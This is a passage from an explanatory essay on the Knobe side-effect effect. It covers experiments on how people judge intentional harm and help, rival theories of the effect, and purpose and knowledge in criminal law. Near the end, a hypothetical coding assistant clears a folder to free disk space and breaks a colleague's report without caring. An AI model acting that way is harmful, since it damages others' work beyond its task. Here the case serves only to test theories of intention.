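In 2022 Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler published three studies that tested the assumption by separating the parts of the long sentence. In all three, they used the harmful version of the story and recruited people in North America through Google advertisements for a free personality test.

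In one study, 67 people ranked four statements by how much they agreed with each. The statements covered every combination of accepting or rejecting two claims. The first claim was that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and the second was that he harmed it knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. Anyone who thought he was to blame but did not think the harm was intentional could rank that combination first. On the pragmatic account, most people should have done so.

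Only 21% did, whereas 52% ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first. When only these two statements are compared, 66% ranked the one that affirmed intention higher. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be from about 54% to 77%. This is fairly good evidence that people prefer that statement, but the size of the preference is uncertain.

The remaining 18 people (27%) gave first place to one of the two statements saying that the chairman had not acted knowingly and should not be blamed. This is a strange choice, since the vice-president tells him what will happen. Some of these people may have read the ranking backwards, with 1 as the lowest place, and others may have paid little attention. Of the other 49 people, 35 put "intentional and blameworthy" first.

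### People who agreed with both

A ranking forces people to prefer one statement even if they would accept several, so in the second study 250 people instead rated their agreement from −3 to +3. Fifty rated all four statements side by side, and the other 200 rated only one each.

If people call the harm intentional only to express blame, they should be less willing to do so when they can also see a statement that blames the chairman without saying he caused the harm intentionally. But agreement with "intentional and blameworthy" was almost the same whether people saw that statement alone or with the other three. Among those who rated all four, 80% agreed with it. A modest drop could easily go undetected in groups of 50, though a complete reversal would have been obvious.

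People in the same study also tended to agree with "not intentional but blameworthy", which replicated Lindauer and Southwood's main finding. Exactly half of those who saw all four statements agreed with both that statement and "intentional and blameworthy", even though the two seem to contradict each other.

People would produce this pattern if they rated a long statement by averaging its parts, because three of the four claims in each statement are about knowledge, responsibility and blame. The ratings depended heavily on whether a statement said that the chairman was to blame, and hardly at all on whether it said that he acted intentionally. The difference between the two statements that blamed him favoured "intentional", but it was small enough that chance might explain it. Such ratings mostly reflect how guilty people think the chairman is, so they are weak evidence about intention for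 either side of the dispute.

Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler looked instead at the word "but". It doesn't fit well with one way readers might have taken the long sentence, as saying that the chairman did something worse than harm the environment intentionally. We do sometimes deny a description because it is too weak, as when somebody says of a storm, "It wasn't windy, it was a hurricane." However, "It wasn't windy, but it was a hurricane" sounds odd, and the sentence about the chairman also has "but he" after the denial.

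"But" can also signal a contrast. In "he did not harm it intentionally, but he harmed it knowingly", the contrast suggests a narrow meaning of "intentionally", that he wanted the harm or used it as a means. In "he harmed it intentionally, and he harmed it knowingly", a wider meaning is more natural, on which knowing about the harm and being to blame for it are enough. People could then accept both statements without contradicting themselves, but only by switching meanings between two sentences on the same page, which the three philosophers admit would be surprising.

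The third study avoided long sentences about intention. It first asked 54 people to rate the claim that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment, was responsible and should be blamed. They then rated a separate claim that he harmed it intentionally. Although they had already condemned him strongly enough to satisfy Lindauer and Southwood, they still agreed with the second claim, on average slightly more than with the first.

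None of the 54 people accepted the first statement and rejected the second, the combination most people believe according to the pragmatic account. If even 6% of people would give that combination, a sample of 54 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

The finding that nobody blamed the chairman while denying that the harm was intentional is probably a little misleading, because the German survey did find such people. Rating the two claims one after the other may have encouraged people to give them similar scores. But that could hardly explain the result if most people privately denied that the harm was intentional. Of the three studies, this one is the strongest evidence against the pragmatic account.

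### "Knowingly" or "intentionally"?

A second group of critics objected to the question itself. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) suspected that a yes/no question about "intentionally" forces people to use a word they would not have chosen. Someone who thinks the chairman acted recklessly or with full knowledge cannot say so, and "yes" is closer to that view than "no".

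Guglielmo and Malle gave people the harmful version and asked them to choose the correct and most accurate description of what the chairman did. The options were that he had harmed the environment "willingly", "knowingly", "intentionally" or "purposefully". According to Cova, 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally". Guglielmo and Malle concluded that people distinguish between the two words even when an action is immoral, and that blame does not affect judgments of intention.

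The result is strikingly different from Knobe's 82%, but the question was different too. Choosing the most accurate description means picking only one, and the others can still be true. A robin is a bird, but few people would choose "bird" as the most accurate name for it if "robin" were on the list.

Guglielmo and Malle have a good answer to this. People usually prefer the more informative of two true descriptions, so they call a robin a "robin" rather than a "bird". Under the five-component model, anyone who does something intentionally is also aware of doing it, so "intentionally" is more informative than "knowingly". If people thought both words were true of the chairman, we would expect them to choose "intentionally". Their choice of "knowingly" suggests that they didn't think "intentionally" was true of him.

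Cova tested this method by rewriting the story so that harming the environment was a means to the chairman's goal instead of a side effect. Nearly every theory of intentional action, including the five-component model, counts means as intentional, so the right answer was hardly in dispute. If people choose "intentionally" whenever they think it is true and more informative, they should have chosen it here.

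They rarely did. Either people don't believe that we bring about our means intentionally, or the four-way choice misses even clear cases of intentional action. The second is much more plausible, because the first would overturn the model Malle wanted to defend. Perhaps "knowingly" is the most popular choice because the vice-president's warning is the most prominent thing in the story, whatever part the harm plays in the chairman's plan.

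In *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?*, Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul (2016) first tested whether people's answers reflect what they think. They found that the standard questions do not exaggerate how intentional people consider an outcome. In two more studies, they measured non-moral factors that might explain the effect, such as the desires and beliefs people attribute to the agent. After they controlled for these, moral evaluations still accounted for part of the difference in how intentional people considered good and bad side effects. This result is correlational, so it depends on how well they measured the other factors, but it suggests that better questions would not remove the effect entirely.

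### How much depends on the answers people can give

People still call the chairman's harm intentional when they rate the claim on a scale instead of answering yes or no, when they rank it against a statement that blames him just as severely, and when they have already condemned him. But when "knowingly" is also an option, almost nobody picks "intentionally" as the best word. A person who answers "yes, intentionally" has accepted a word the researcher supplied, and might never have used it if asked what the chairman did wrong.

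In their 2022 studies, Sytsma and his colleagues gave nobody the helpful version, so they could not measure how far the gap between the two versions shrinks when people have better options. The answers about harm stayed well on the side of "intentional", which is enough to reject the claim that people privately deny the harm was intentional. But the studies do not rule out a smaller pragmatic influence that adds some points to the figure for harm.

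Another difficulty for the pragmatic account is that people sometimes call a side effect intentional when they see little to blame, which a wish to express blame can't explain. Cova reports that most people who read a story about sales in New Jersey said that the chairperson intentionally lowered the sales but did not intentionally raise them. Yet they blamed the chairperson for the fall no more than they gave praise for the rise. Many of the autistic adults who read about ugly street furniture also called the result intentional without condemning the mayor.

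Readers may also be sincere but interpret the questions about helping and harming differently. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, report four experiments that support this idea. They argue that people take a question about intentional helping literally, but don't take one about intentional harming in the same way. If so, the two percentages in a typical experiment are answers to different questions, even though only one word has changed.

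The surrounding story can matter as much as the answer options. *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect* (Lau and Reisenzein, 2016) reports four experiments with 565 German speakers. In the first, most participants did not call the bad side effects intentional, unlike the Germans who read the chairman story in the household survey.

Nichols and Ulatowski asked people to explain their answers about the chairman. Those who said he did not act intentionally tended to mention his motives, while those who said he did tended to mention what he knew. Two readers could therefore agree that he foresaw the damage and wanted only profit, yet give opposite answers and both mean them literally.

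## Test cases that separate the explanations

If people mean it when they say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, something in the story must lead them to think so. The two versions of the story differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't identify what it is. Harming the environment is bad, breaks a norm and attracts blame. It is also a drawback the chairman accepts to make the profit, and most people would expect a chairman to have some qualms about it. Helping the environment has none of these features. Since almost any theory could account for the 2003 results, researchers wrote new stories that have some of these features without the others.

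### A law that people ought to break

In 2007 Knobe published a story about a company in Nazi Germany, where the authorities use a racial identification law to find people and send them to concentration camps. The vice-president tells the chairman that planned changes to the company will violate this law or, in the other version, conform to it. The chairman doesn't care and makes the changes. Beebe and Jensen later used this story for their question about knowledge.

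Almost all readers today think that violating the law would be good and conforming to it bad. If the badness of a side effect leads people to call it intentional, they should say that the chairman conformed to the law intentionally but did not violate it intentionally. But according to Hindriks, 81% thought he violated the law intentionally, while only 30% thought he conformed to it intentionally.

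Breaking a norm may therefore matter more than doing something bad. Cova's *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* describes such a proposal by the philosopher Richard Holton (2010). A person violates a norm intentionally if she does so knowingly, but she conforms to it intentionally only if it guides her, so that she would act differently if the norm were different. A driver who stays at 50 because her van rattles at higher speeds conforms to a speed limit of 60, but not intentionally. If she is late for a ferry and knowingly does 70, she breaks the limit intentionally, even though she cares only about catching the ferry.

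Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, make the same prediction for a different reason. Someone who follows a rule may agree with it, fear the penalty or never have thought about it, so an observer learns little about her from her behaviour. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule probably has an attitude strong enough to overcome the usual reasons to follow it. Uttich and Lombrozo found the usual asymmetry among adults even when the side effect only followed or broke an arbitrary convention, and German children showed a similar asymmetry with the rule about bunnies in Filla Land. But when Papadopoulos (2024) gave the agent a psychiatric diagnosis to change the norms that readers applied, their ratings of intentionality did not change. This result counts against the account only if the diagnosis did change what readers expected of the agent.

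The law story does not rule out a role for badness. "Violate" and "conform" are words about norms, so the question directs readers' attention to the rule and away from its victims. Asking whether the chairman intentionally protected the people the law threatened would be a closer parallel to asking whether he helped the environment. A quick reaction against law-breaking could also influence readers' answers before they reflect on how evil this law was.

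### The agent's values or the reader's

Hindriks instead takes the law story to show that the agent's view of the side effect matters and the reader's does not. On this account, a person brings about a side effect intentionally if he expects it, believes it is a reason against his plan, and carries out the plan without caring. The chairman in Germany knows he has a reason to obey the law and ignores that reason. The chairman in the 2003 story ignores a reason to stop when his programme will harm the environment, but has no such reason when it will help. This account keeps the old idea that acting intentionally depends on what is in the agent's mind, and morality matters only as something the agent knows about.

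Cova tested the account with a story in which the agent's values are the reverse of the reader's. Joe's parents raised him to believe that he has a duty to rid the world of non-white people, but he is indifferent to them. He sees a runaway trolley heading for five white workmen and diverts it to save them. In the first version, this kills a black workman on the other track. In the second, it also saves a black workman standing with the five. Joe says that he should be glad about the death, or sad about the rescue, but doesn't care.

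By Joe's standards, only the rescue counts against diverting the trolley, so Hindriks's account implies that he saved the man intentionally in one version but did not kill him intentionally in the other. Among the 83 readers who agreed that the outcome was a side effect, agreement that Joe acted intentionally averaged 4.3 out of 7 for the killing and 3.1 for the rescue. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the one the account predicts. But 4.3 is too close to the midpoint of 4 to show that readers in general thought the killing was intentional.

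Cova also asked readers of the chairman story whether the chairman thought that harming the environment "counted as a reason" not to start the programme. They firmly disagreed, averaging 1.7 out of 7. This is weaker evidence against the account than Joe's case. Readers might believe that the chairman knew he ought to hold back, but still deny that the harm counted as a reason for him, because he gave it no weight.

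The results from the German story and Joe's story seem to conflict. In the first, readers' answers followed a rule they rejected, and in the second, their own morality. Perhaps this is because a whole society enforced the German law, whereas Joe's duty existed only in his head. People can take an official rule into account without approving of it.

### A free cup and an extra dollar

The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested in 2008 that the effect has nothing special to do with morality. In *The Knobe Effect*, Feltz reports the two stories Machery used to support this. In both, a man in a shop asks for the largest drink. The cashier tells him in one story that it comes in a commemorative cup, and in the other that the price has gone up by a dollar. Each time he says he doesn't care and just wants the largest drink. 45% of participants said he bought the cup intentionally, but 95% said he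 paid the extra dollar intentionally.

Paying a dollar more for a drink isn't wrong, and nobody would blame the man for it. Machery's trade-off hypothesis is that people think of a cost as something we accept intentionally in order to get a benefit. On this view, damage to the environment is a cost the chairman accepts in order to make a profit. Helping the environment isn't a cost, so people don't have the same reason to call it intentional.

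Feltz objects that neither drink story involves a side effect. The man pays the dollar as a means of getting the drink, and getting the cup is not a separate event from buying the drink. Machery conceded this. The five-component model already implies that people pay for things intentionally, so the 95% figure is not evidence for a new theory.

Other stories include a cost but do not produce the expected answer. In one by Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow (2004), a terrorist discovers that somebody else has planted a bomb in a nightclub full of Americans. He is delighted until he learns that his son is inside. He thinks it is wrong to save Americans, but he can't save his son without saving them too, so he defuses the bomb. Saving the Americans is a cost to him, yet when Cova ran the story in a later study, only 23% of participants said he saved them intentionally.

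Machery could reply that the reader has to see the outcome as a cost, and few readers would see it that way. Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the 'Trade-off Hypothesis' Worth Trading For?*, criticised his proposal for leaving open whose view of the cost matters. An earlier story of theirs is a problem for him whoever's view matters. A city planner feels terrible because his plan to reduce pollution will put people out of work. He and the reader can both see unemployment as a cost of cleaner air, but Hindriks reports that only 29% said the planner increased it intentionally. Mallon, in *Knobe versus Machery*, found the asymmetry in stories that nobody could plausibly describe as trade-offs.

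Still, the idea of a cost fits some cases that are hard to explain by morality. In the New Jersey story, most readers say that the company's president lowered sales intentionally, but when Phelan and Sarkissian asked readers whether the fall in sales was bad, most said it wasn't.

### Blame that distorts the judgment

The psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer think that people want to blame the chairman and that this corrupts their judgment. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017) explains how this could work. People normally decide how much to blame somebody by asking how much control he had, including whether he wanted what happened. But the chairman's remark and the damage to the environment provoke an immediate negative reaction. Readers then look for evidence to justify the blame they already want to give, and interpret his state of mind to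 fit. In the helpful version they have nothing to blame him for, so they notice that he wasn't trying to help.

Nadelhoffer supported this with a story about a thief who is driving away from a crime. A man jumps onto the car, the thief shakes him off, and the man dies. The thief doesn't care about the man and only wants to escape. When the man was a policeman trying to stop the thief, 37% said the thief killed him intentionally, compared with only 10% when he was a carjacker. According to Feltz, average blame was 5.1 out of 6 for the policeman's death and 2.0 for the carjacker's. The thief knows and wants the same things in both versions. However, people may also expect a driver to be more reluctant to kill a policeman than a carjacker, and that expectation could influence their answers even if they have no wish to blame him.

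Nadelhoffer also tested a case in which an indifferent person seems praiseworthy. Jason and a friend are competing in an essay contest. Jason helps the friend edit his essay, doesn't care that this lowers his own chances, and loses. People praised Jason, and 55% said he lowered his chances intentionally. If praise can influence these judgments as blame does, people may say the helpful chairman didn't act intentionally because they don't want to praise him. But Jason's lower chances are a cost to him, so Machery's explanation could also account for the result.

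People can blame somebody heavily without calling the harm intentional. In one of Knobe's experiments, participants gave a drunk driver who killed a family of five an average blame rating of 5.3 out of 6, yet 96% said he killed them unintentionally. The driver did not foresee the deaths, though, so his state of mind is less open to interpretation than the chairman's.

Oda (2023) gave 258 Japanese adults new endings to the story of the lieutenant on Thompson Hill and found another difference between blame and intention. In one ending, the lieutenant sends his men into the line of fire, as before, but nobody dies. The median rating of intentionality was still 7 out of 8, compared with 5 when he sent them out of danger. Readers blamed him more if five or ten men died, but their ratings of intentionality did not reliably increase. Almost half chose the top rating even when nobody died, so ratings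 had little room to rise. Even so, people seem to have responded mainly to what the lieutenant expected when he gave the order.

### Evidence on emotion

If blame distorts judgments of intention, anger is a likely cause. In *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) concluded that emotion makes harm seem more intentional, while beliefs about how people commonly behave make help seem less intentional.

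Researchers first tested whether emotion could explain the whole effect. They gave 386 people the harmful and helpful chairman stories and a dull third one, in which the chairman's plan turns a product yellow. If emotion explained the effect, the colour change should have seemed the least intentional, because almost nobody reacted emotionally to it. But people rated it as more intentional than the help to the environment.

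Ngo and colleagues then scanned the brains of 16 people as they judged 40 pairs of stories. In harmful stories, more negative emotional reactions went with higher ratings of intentionality, but the ratings did not clearly depend on how common people thought the agent's behaviour was. Stronger activity in the amygdala, a brain region that researchers associate with emotion, also went with more negative reactions and higher ratings in these stories. In helpful stories, the rarer people thought the behaviour was, the less intentional they considered the help, and their emotions made no difference. A model in which blame influences judgments of intention fitted the data better than one in which those judgments influence blame.

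All of this evidence is correlational. Díaz and colleagues point out that the amygdala is also active in non-emotional processes. They add that when people rate how harming the environment makes them feel, from very negative to very positive, they may just be expressing disapproval of it.

To test anger more directly, Díaz and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, people who were prone to anger rated the chairman's harm as slightly less intentional than others did. In the second, 238 people described either something that had made them extremely angry or their last trip to buy groceries, and then judged both chairmen. The median gap between ratings of the two chairmen was 16 points in one group and 17 in the other, on a 21-point scale. The third study used stories in which the agent had a more respectable goal, so that ratings would not already be at the maximum. Neither anger nor amusement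 made a difference.

The writing task did not make people very angry. At the end of the second study, their median anger rating was 1 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 0 in the other group. Anger about one's own life may also have little effect on what one thinks of a chairman. But other evidence also suggests that emotion does not cause the asymmetry. Patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes important for emotion show the usual asymmetry, as do adolescents with psychopathic traits. Ngo and colleagues reply that the patients' amygdalas were intact.

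All of this is consistent with Alicke's view, since he never claimed that the desire to blame has to be emotional. In all three of their studies, Díaz and colleagues found that people who held the agent more responsible also considered the side effect more intentional. They suggest that an unemotional motive to blame may be influencing these judgments.

### A standard that moves with the outcome

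Pettit and Knobe explain the effect without appealing to distortion. They compare "intentionally" to words such as "cold". If a cup of coffee and a glass of beer are both at 20°C, we call the coffee cold but not the beer, because we expect coffee to be hotter. The word still describes temperature, but the standard depends on the drink.

For "intentionally", the scale runs from being strongly against an outcome (−5 in the table) to being strongly in favour of it (+5). People call the outcome intentional if the agent's attitude is far enough above the default, which is the attitude they expect someone to take towards that outcome. The numbers in the table are invented.

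| Side effect | Default attitude | Chairman's attitude | Position on the scale | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −3 | 0 | 3 above the default | Intentional |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | Level with the default | Not intentional |
| Help | +3 | 0 | 3 below the default | Not intentional |

The chairman's attitude stays at 0 while the default moves, so changing his attitude should also change the answers. Guglielmo and Malle wrote a version in which the chief executive regards the harm as unfortunate, which would put him at perhaps −2. The share who called the harm intentional fell from 87% to 40%. *Explaining the Knobe effect* (Wagner 2014) discusses a study by Joshua Shepherd in which the chairman welcomes the news that his programme will help the environment. In that study, 62.5% said that he helped intentionally, compared with 34% for an indifferent chairman. However, Shepherd found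 no significant effect of the agent's attitude when the side effect was bad, so the evidence on regret is mixed.

The default should also depend on the reader. *Intensity of Caring About an Action's Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor's Intentions* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments. The first asked Chinese students which of nine possible events they would care about most and least. Many cared most about losing job opportunities and least about a quarrel between two companies. In stories about the event each student cared about most, 55% said that the agent intended the bad side effect and 8% the good one. In stories about the event they cared about least, 22% said that the agent intended the bad side effect and 24% the good one, so the asymmetry disappeared. The second experiment used only the chairman story. Of the students who cared most about the environment,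 63% said that he intended the harm, compared with 13% of those who cared least, but these groups had only 16 and 15 people.

Pettit and Knobe's account has trouble explaining the Nazi Germany case if the default is what people morally *ought* to want. Readers think the chairman ought to want to break the law, so his indifference falls below the default, and the account predicts that they will deny he broke it intentionally. The account can explain the case if the default is what people *usually* want, because company chairmen usually prefer not to break the law. It can then explain the extra dollar too, since customers usually prefer not to pay more. But then morality is just one source of the expectations that set the default, and the effect is not specifically about morality.

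### What the chairman values

Other theorists hold that readers are simply drawing conclusions about the chairman's mind. In *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect*, for example, Sripada (2011) proposes that readers look beyond what the agent wants at the moment and consider whether the outcome fits his deeper, more lasting values.

In both stories, the chairman wants profit and says "I don't care at all" about the effect on the environment. Readers of either story conclude that he places no value on nature, and perhaps holds it in contempt. Harming the environment fits those values, so it seems to express who he is, and readers call it intentional. Helping it goes against them, so the help looks like an accidental result of pursuing profit. Readers can reach both answers without morally judging either outcome.

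The account also fits the cases of Joe and the terrorist. Joe believes that black people should die, so the workman's death fits his values and the rescue doesn't. The terrorist's values are opposed to saving Americans, and few people say that he saved them intentionally. The account works less well if the chairman is truly indifferent, because harm and help would then fit his values equally badly. For it to explain the chairman's case, readers have to hear some hostility in his remark. There is a little evidence that they do. When Tannenbaum and his colleagues asked about the chairman's "desire", readers denied less firmly that he wanted the harm than that he wanted the help, though they leaned towards denying both.

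### What difference his attitude made

According to Quillien and German, people think an agent did something intentionally to the extent that it depended causally on his attitude toward it, meaning how much he wanted it to happen or not to happen. The attitude must also work in the normal way, by influencing his decision. If advisers read a king's mind with a brain sensor and build the bridge he would have liked, his desire causes the bridge to be built, but he doesn't build it intentionally.

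To apply the definition, we need to know how people judge causes. They tend to imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and the alternatives that come to mind are usually the normal ones. After a forest fire, people imagine that lightning had not struck, not that the air had contained no oxygen. They therefore say that the lightning caused the fire, although the fire needed both. The chairman's case then goes as follows:

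1. The chairman doesn't care about the environment.
2. Readers think that people should care about it, so the alternative that comes to mind is a chairman who does.
3. In the harmful version, that chairman would reject the programme and the environment would escape harm. The real chairman's attitude made a difference, so he harmed the environment intentionally.
4. In the helpful version, that chairman would approve the programme too, and the environment would benefit anyway. The real chairman's attitude made no difference, so he did not help intentionally.

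This explanation also fits the other stories. A typical German businessman of the time would have cancelled changes that broke the law, and a customer who minded paying another dollar might have bought a smaller drink. But a terrorist who was glad to save Americans would have defused the bomb anyway.

Quillien and German asked 198 people whether the chairman's lack of care *caused* the environment to be harmed or helped. Average agreement was 7.2 out of 9 for harm and 4.4 for help, compared with 7.3 and 3.1 for the claim that he acted intentionally. This is only modest support, since many other judgments show a similar asymmetry. They also had one group rate how intentional 19 of the everyday behaviours from the 1997 study were, and another group rate how far each behaviour depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.96.

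A story about a committee is a harder test of the theory. A professor applies for money for new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. If the application needs both votes, B's unusual vote seems to decide the outcome. If one vote is enough, B's vote seems to matter less, because A was going to vote yes anyway. A theory that unusual or norm-breaking behaviour always seems more intentional would predict a higher rating for B in both versions.

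When the application needed both votes, readers thought B had given the professor the computers more intentionally than A had (an average of 5.7 versus 5.2 out of 7). When one vote was enough, the order reversed (4.8 for B and 5.4 for A). Uttich and Lombrozo's theory might explain this if B's vote revealed less about him when it wasn't needed. But readers thought B's vote revealed more than A's by about the same amount in both versions. The differences in intentionality are only about half a point, and Quillien and German excluded about a third of the participants for failing checks. Still, Quillien and German had predicted the reversal, and none of the rival accounts did.

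Lucky killings are hard to explain on the causal account. When Jake's bad shot happens to kill his aunt, his wish to kill her is abnormal, which should make it seem more like the cause of her death. But most bad shots miss, which should make his wish seem less like the cause. Quillien and German admit that current models of causal judgment don't settle which influence should be stronger, and that they have to add an assumption to get the answer people give.

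### One word, several meanings

People may mean different things by "intentionally", which could explain why no single theory succeeds. Nichols and Ulatowski (2007) gave each participant both chairman stories. According to Feltz, roughly a third called both outcomes intentional, a third called neither intentional, and only a third called the harm intentional but not the help. Nichols and Ulatowski concluded that the word can mean either that the agent had a motive or that he knew what would happen. The third who judged harm and help differently may switch between these meanings depending on the outcome.

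Those proportions don't fit the German household survey, which implied that at least 83% of adults would say yes to harm and no to help, provided that reading one story did not affect their answer to the other. But people who read the stories together may notice that they are alike and try to answer consistently, so more of them would give the same answer twice.

Fiery Cushman and Alfred Mele (2008) added stories in which someone wants a result but doesn't believe he will achieve it. Almost everyone thought wanting the result was enough to make it intentional, but people disagreed about whether foreseeing an unwanted result was enough. Cushman and Mele therefore distinguished two concepts of intentional action, one in which foresight is enough and another in which the agent must want the result. They tentatively added a third, in which foresight is enough only if the action is bad. In support,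 they found that people rated the chairman's harm as much less intentional when it came near the end of 16 stories, most of them about harmless side effects. The other stories may have taught people to check whether the agent wanted the result.

Cova describes a related idea, that people choose the meaning of "intentionally" that is relevant to the case. If we expect a person to resist doing something, we ask whether he did it willingly or under pressure, but if we expect him to favour it, we ask whether he did it because he wanted to. The chairman harms the environment willingly, but when he helps it, he doesn't do so because he wants to. On this account, morality influences which question people answer, but both questions are about the chairman's state of mind.

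### Error, feature or sound inference

A later chapter with the same title as Uttich and Lombrozo's paper, *Norms Inform Mental State Ascriptions*, names three views of the person judging. The "biased scientist" tries to describe the agent's mind but makes a mistake. The "intuitive moralist" has concepts that include moral evaluation. The "rational scientist" uses norms as evidence about what the agent thinks and wants.

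Knobe argues that the effect is not an error, partly because it is widespread, appearing in children and in speakers of other languages. That isn't decisive, since many visual illusions are just as widespread. As Hindriks notes, the effect surprises people when they first hear of it, which suggests that they expect intention not to depend on morality. Better evidence of error would be people abandoning their answers on reflection. Ángel Pinillos and colleagues found a smaller asymmetry in people who scored higher on a test of resisting quick but wrong answers, but Ngo and colleagues could not replicate this. Some researchers also see evidence of error in the severity effect.

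Suppose a rater knows that the coding assistant wanted only to free up disk space and had no preference about the colleague's report. The three theories make different predictions about whether the rater will still call breaking the report more intentional than fixing it, as the table shows.

| Explanation | View of the asymmetry | Does it remain for this rater? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame distorts the judgment | Error | Yes, if the rater blames the assistant, though clear evidence leaves less to distort |
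| Knowingly breaking a norm is enough, but conforming requires guidance | Feature of the concept | Yes |
| People accept costs intentionally | Result of how people think about costs, not of the concept of intentional action | Yes, if breaking the report counts as a cost |
| The agent ignores a reason against acting | Feature of the concept | Yes, if the assistant believed that the damage counted against clearing the folder |
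| The default attitude moves | Feature of the concept | Yes |
| The outcome depends on the agent's attitude | Feature of the concept | Yes, if an assistant that cared would have left the folder alone |
| The word has several meanings | Feature of the word | Not if the question fixes one meaning |
| Breaking a norm reveals more about the agent | Sound inference | No, because there is nothing left to infer |
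| The outcome fits the agent's deeper values | Sound inference | Not if the rater also knows that those values are neutral |

Guglielmo and Malle came close to testing this with a story in which the chairman is joyful about helping the environment. Readers thought he wanted to help (3.67 on average) about as much as other readers thought the original chairman wanted to do harm (3.55). Even so, Cova reports, only 56% said the joyful chairman helped intentionally, compared with 87% who said the original one did harm intentionally. Later studies found the same. Differences in what readers think the agent wanted therefore do not seem to explain the whole effect.

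The experiment matched the two chairmen's desires but not their deeper values, so it is weaker evidence against Sripada's account than against a theory based on desire alone. It also relied on readers' impressions of what each chairman wanted, whereas the rater in the example knows for certain that the assistant is indifferent. But if Pettit and Knobe are right, the rater will still expect an assistant to mind breaking a colleague's report and to welcome fixing it, and so will answer differently in the two cases.

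## Purpose and knowledge in criminal law

A juror deciding what a defendant meant to do faces much the same task as the rater judging the coding assistant, but the juror's answer can send someone to prison for decades. Most serious offences require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Two people can kill in the same way, yet one may be guilty of murder and the other of manslaughter because of what each wanted or knew.

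### Four states of mind and one bomb

American legislators used to describe guilty states of mind in many ways. Malle and Nelson cite a national commission that found 78 mental states in federal statutes. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, tried to bring some order to this with its Model Penal Code. The Code is a template, not a law, but about two-thirds of the states have adopted at least parts of it.

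Section 2.02 of the Code sets out four states of mind. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, give the definitions that apply to the results of an act:

- A person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is his "conscious object".
- He causes it *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.
- He causes it *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause it.
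- He causes it *negligently* if he should be aware of such a risk but isn't.

Criminal lawyers often illustrate the difference between purpose and knowledge with a man who puts a bomb on a plane for the insurance money. Suppose Victor has insured his wife's life and hides the bomb in her suitcase. The insurer will pay only if she dies, so her death is his means of getting the money, and he kills her purposely.

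Suppose that Victor has insured a crate of worthless machine parts and sends it by cargo plane with a bomb inside. He wants to destroy the crate over the sea and has nothing against the two pilots. If they parachuted to safety, his plan would still succeed. But he knows they are practically certain to die, so he kills them knowingly. Their deaths are a side effect in the same sense as the harm to the environment in the chairman's case.

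In a third version, Victor sets the bomb to go off at night, when the plane will be in its hangar. He knows that cleaners sometimes work late, but he doesn't check and goes ahead. If a cleaner dies, Victor has killed him recklessly. If it never occurred to Victor that anybody might be in the hangar, although any careful person would have thought of it, he has killed the cleaner negligently. (Victor commits other serious crimes in every version, and in many states a killing in the course of such a crime can itself be murder.)

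Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is a lesser offence. The jury in the cargo case can therefore convict Victor of murder without deciding whether he killed the pilots "intentionally". Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, quote the Code's official commentary, which calls the line between purpose and knowledge "inconsequential for most purposes of liability". In homicide cases, the line between knowledge and recklessness matters much more, because it usually separates murder from manslaughter.

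The line between purpose and knowledge matters when the law requires purpose, as it often does in discrimination cases. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that gave veterans priority for public jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, so the legislators almost certainly foresaw the effect on women. But the US Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that purposeful discrimination means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If the judges had applied "intentionally" as most people apply it to the chairman, they might have reached the opposite result.

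### Where other countries draw the line

English murder law has no separate category of knowledge. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to kill or to cause serious injury, so courts have had to decide whether a foreseen death can count as an intended one. Lawyers call a result that someone foresees but does not desire "obliquely" intended, a term from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

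The courts have changed their minds about how certain the result must be. In *Hyam v. DPP* (1975), Mrs Hyam had poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letter box and lit it, and the fire killed Mrs Booth's two daughters. Mrs Hyam said she only wanted to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld her murder conviction because she had foreseen that serious harm was highly probable. In *R v. Nedrick* (1986), Lord Lane set a higher standard, saying that jurors might find the inference of intention irresistible if the defendant realised that death or serious harm was practically inevitable, however little he wanted it.

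The House of Lords adopted this standard, with a change of wording, in *R v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died. The trial judge had told the jury it could convict him of murder if he realised there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. They held that if a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, jurors may find that he intended it only if they are sure that it was virtually certain and that he realised this.

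The word "may" leaves the jury some freedom. A pilot who steers a failing plane away from a school and into a farmhouse, knowing that the farmer is inside, is as certain of the farmer's death as Victor is of the pilots' deaths. The rule's wording seems to let a jury find that Victor intended to kill but this pilot did not. If so, English law allows jurors' moral views to affect whether they find intention.

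German criminal law's general term for intent, *Vorsatz*, is broader. It covers aiming at a result, knowing that the result will follow (*dolus directus* in the second degree), and seeing that it might follow and accepting that (*dolus eventualis*). A person who seriously trusts that the result won't happen is only negligent. The table shows how the three systems would classify the deaths Victor causes.

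| What Victor does | Model Penal Code | English law | German law |
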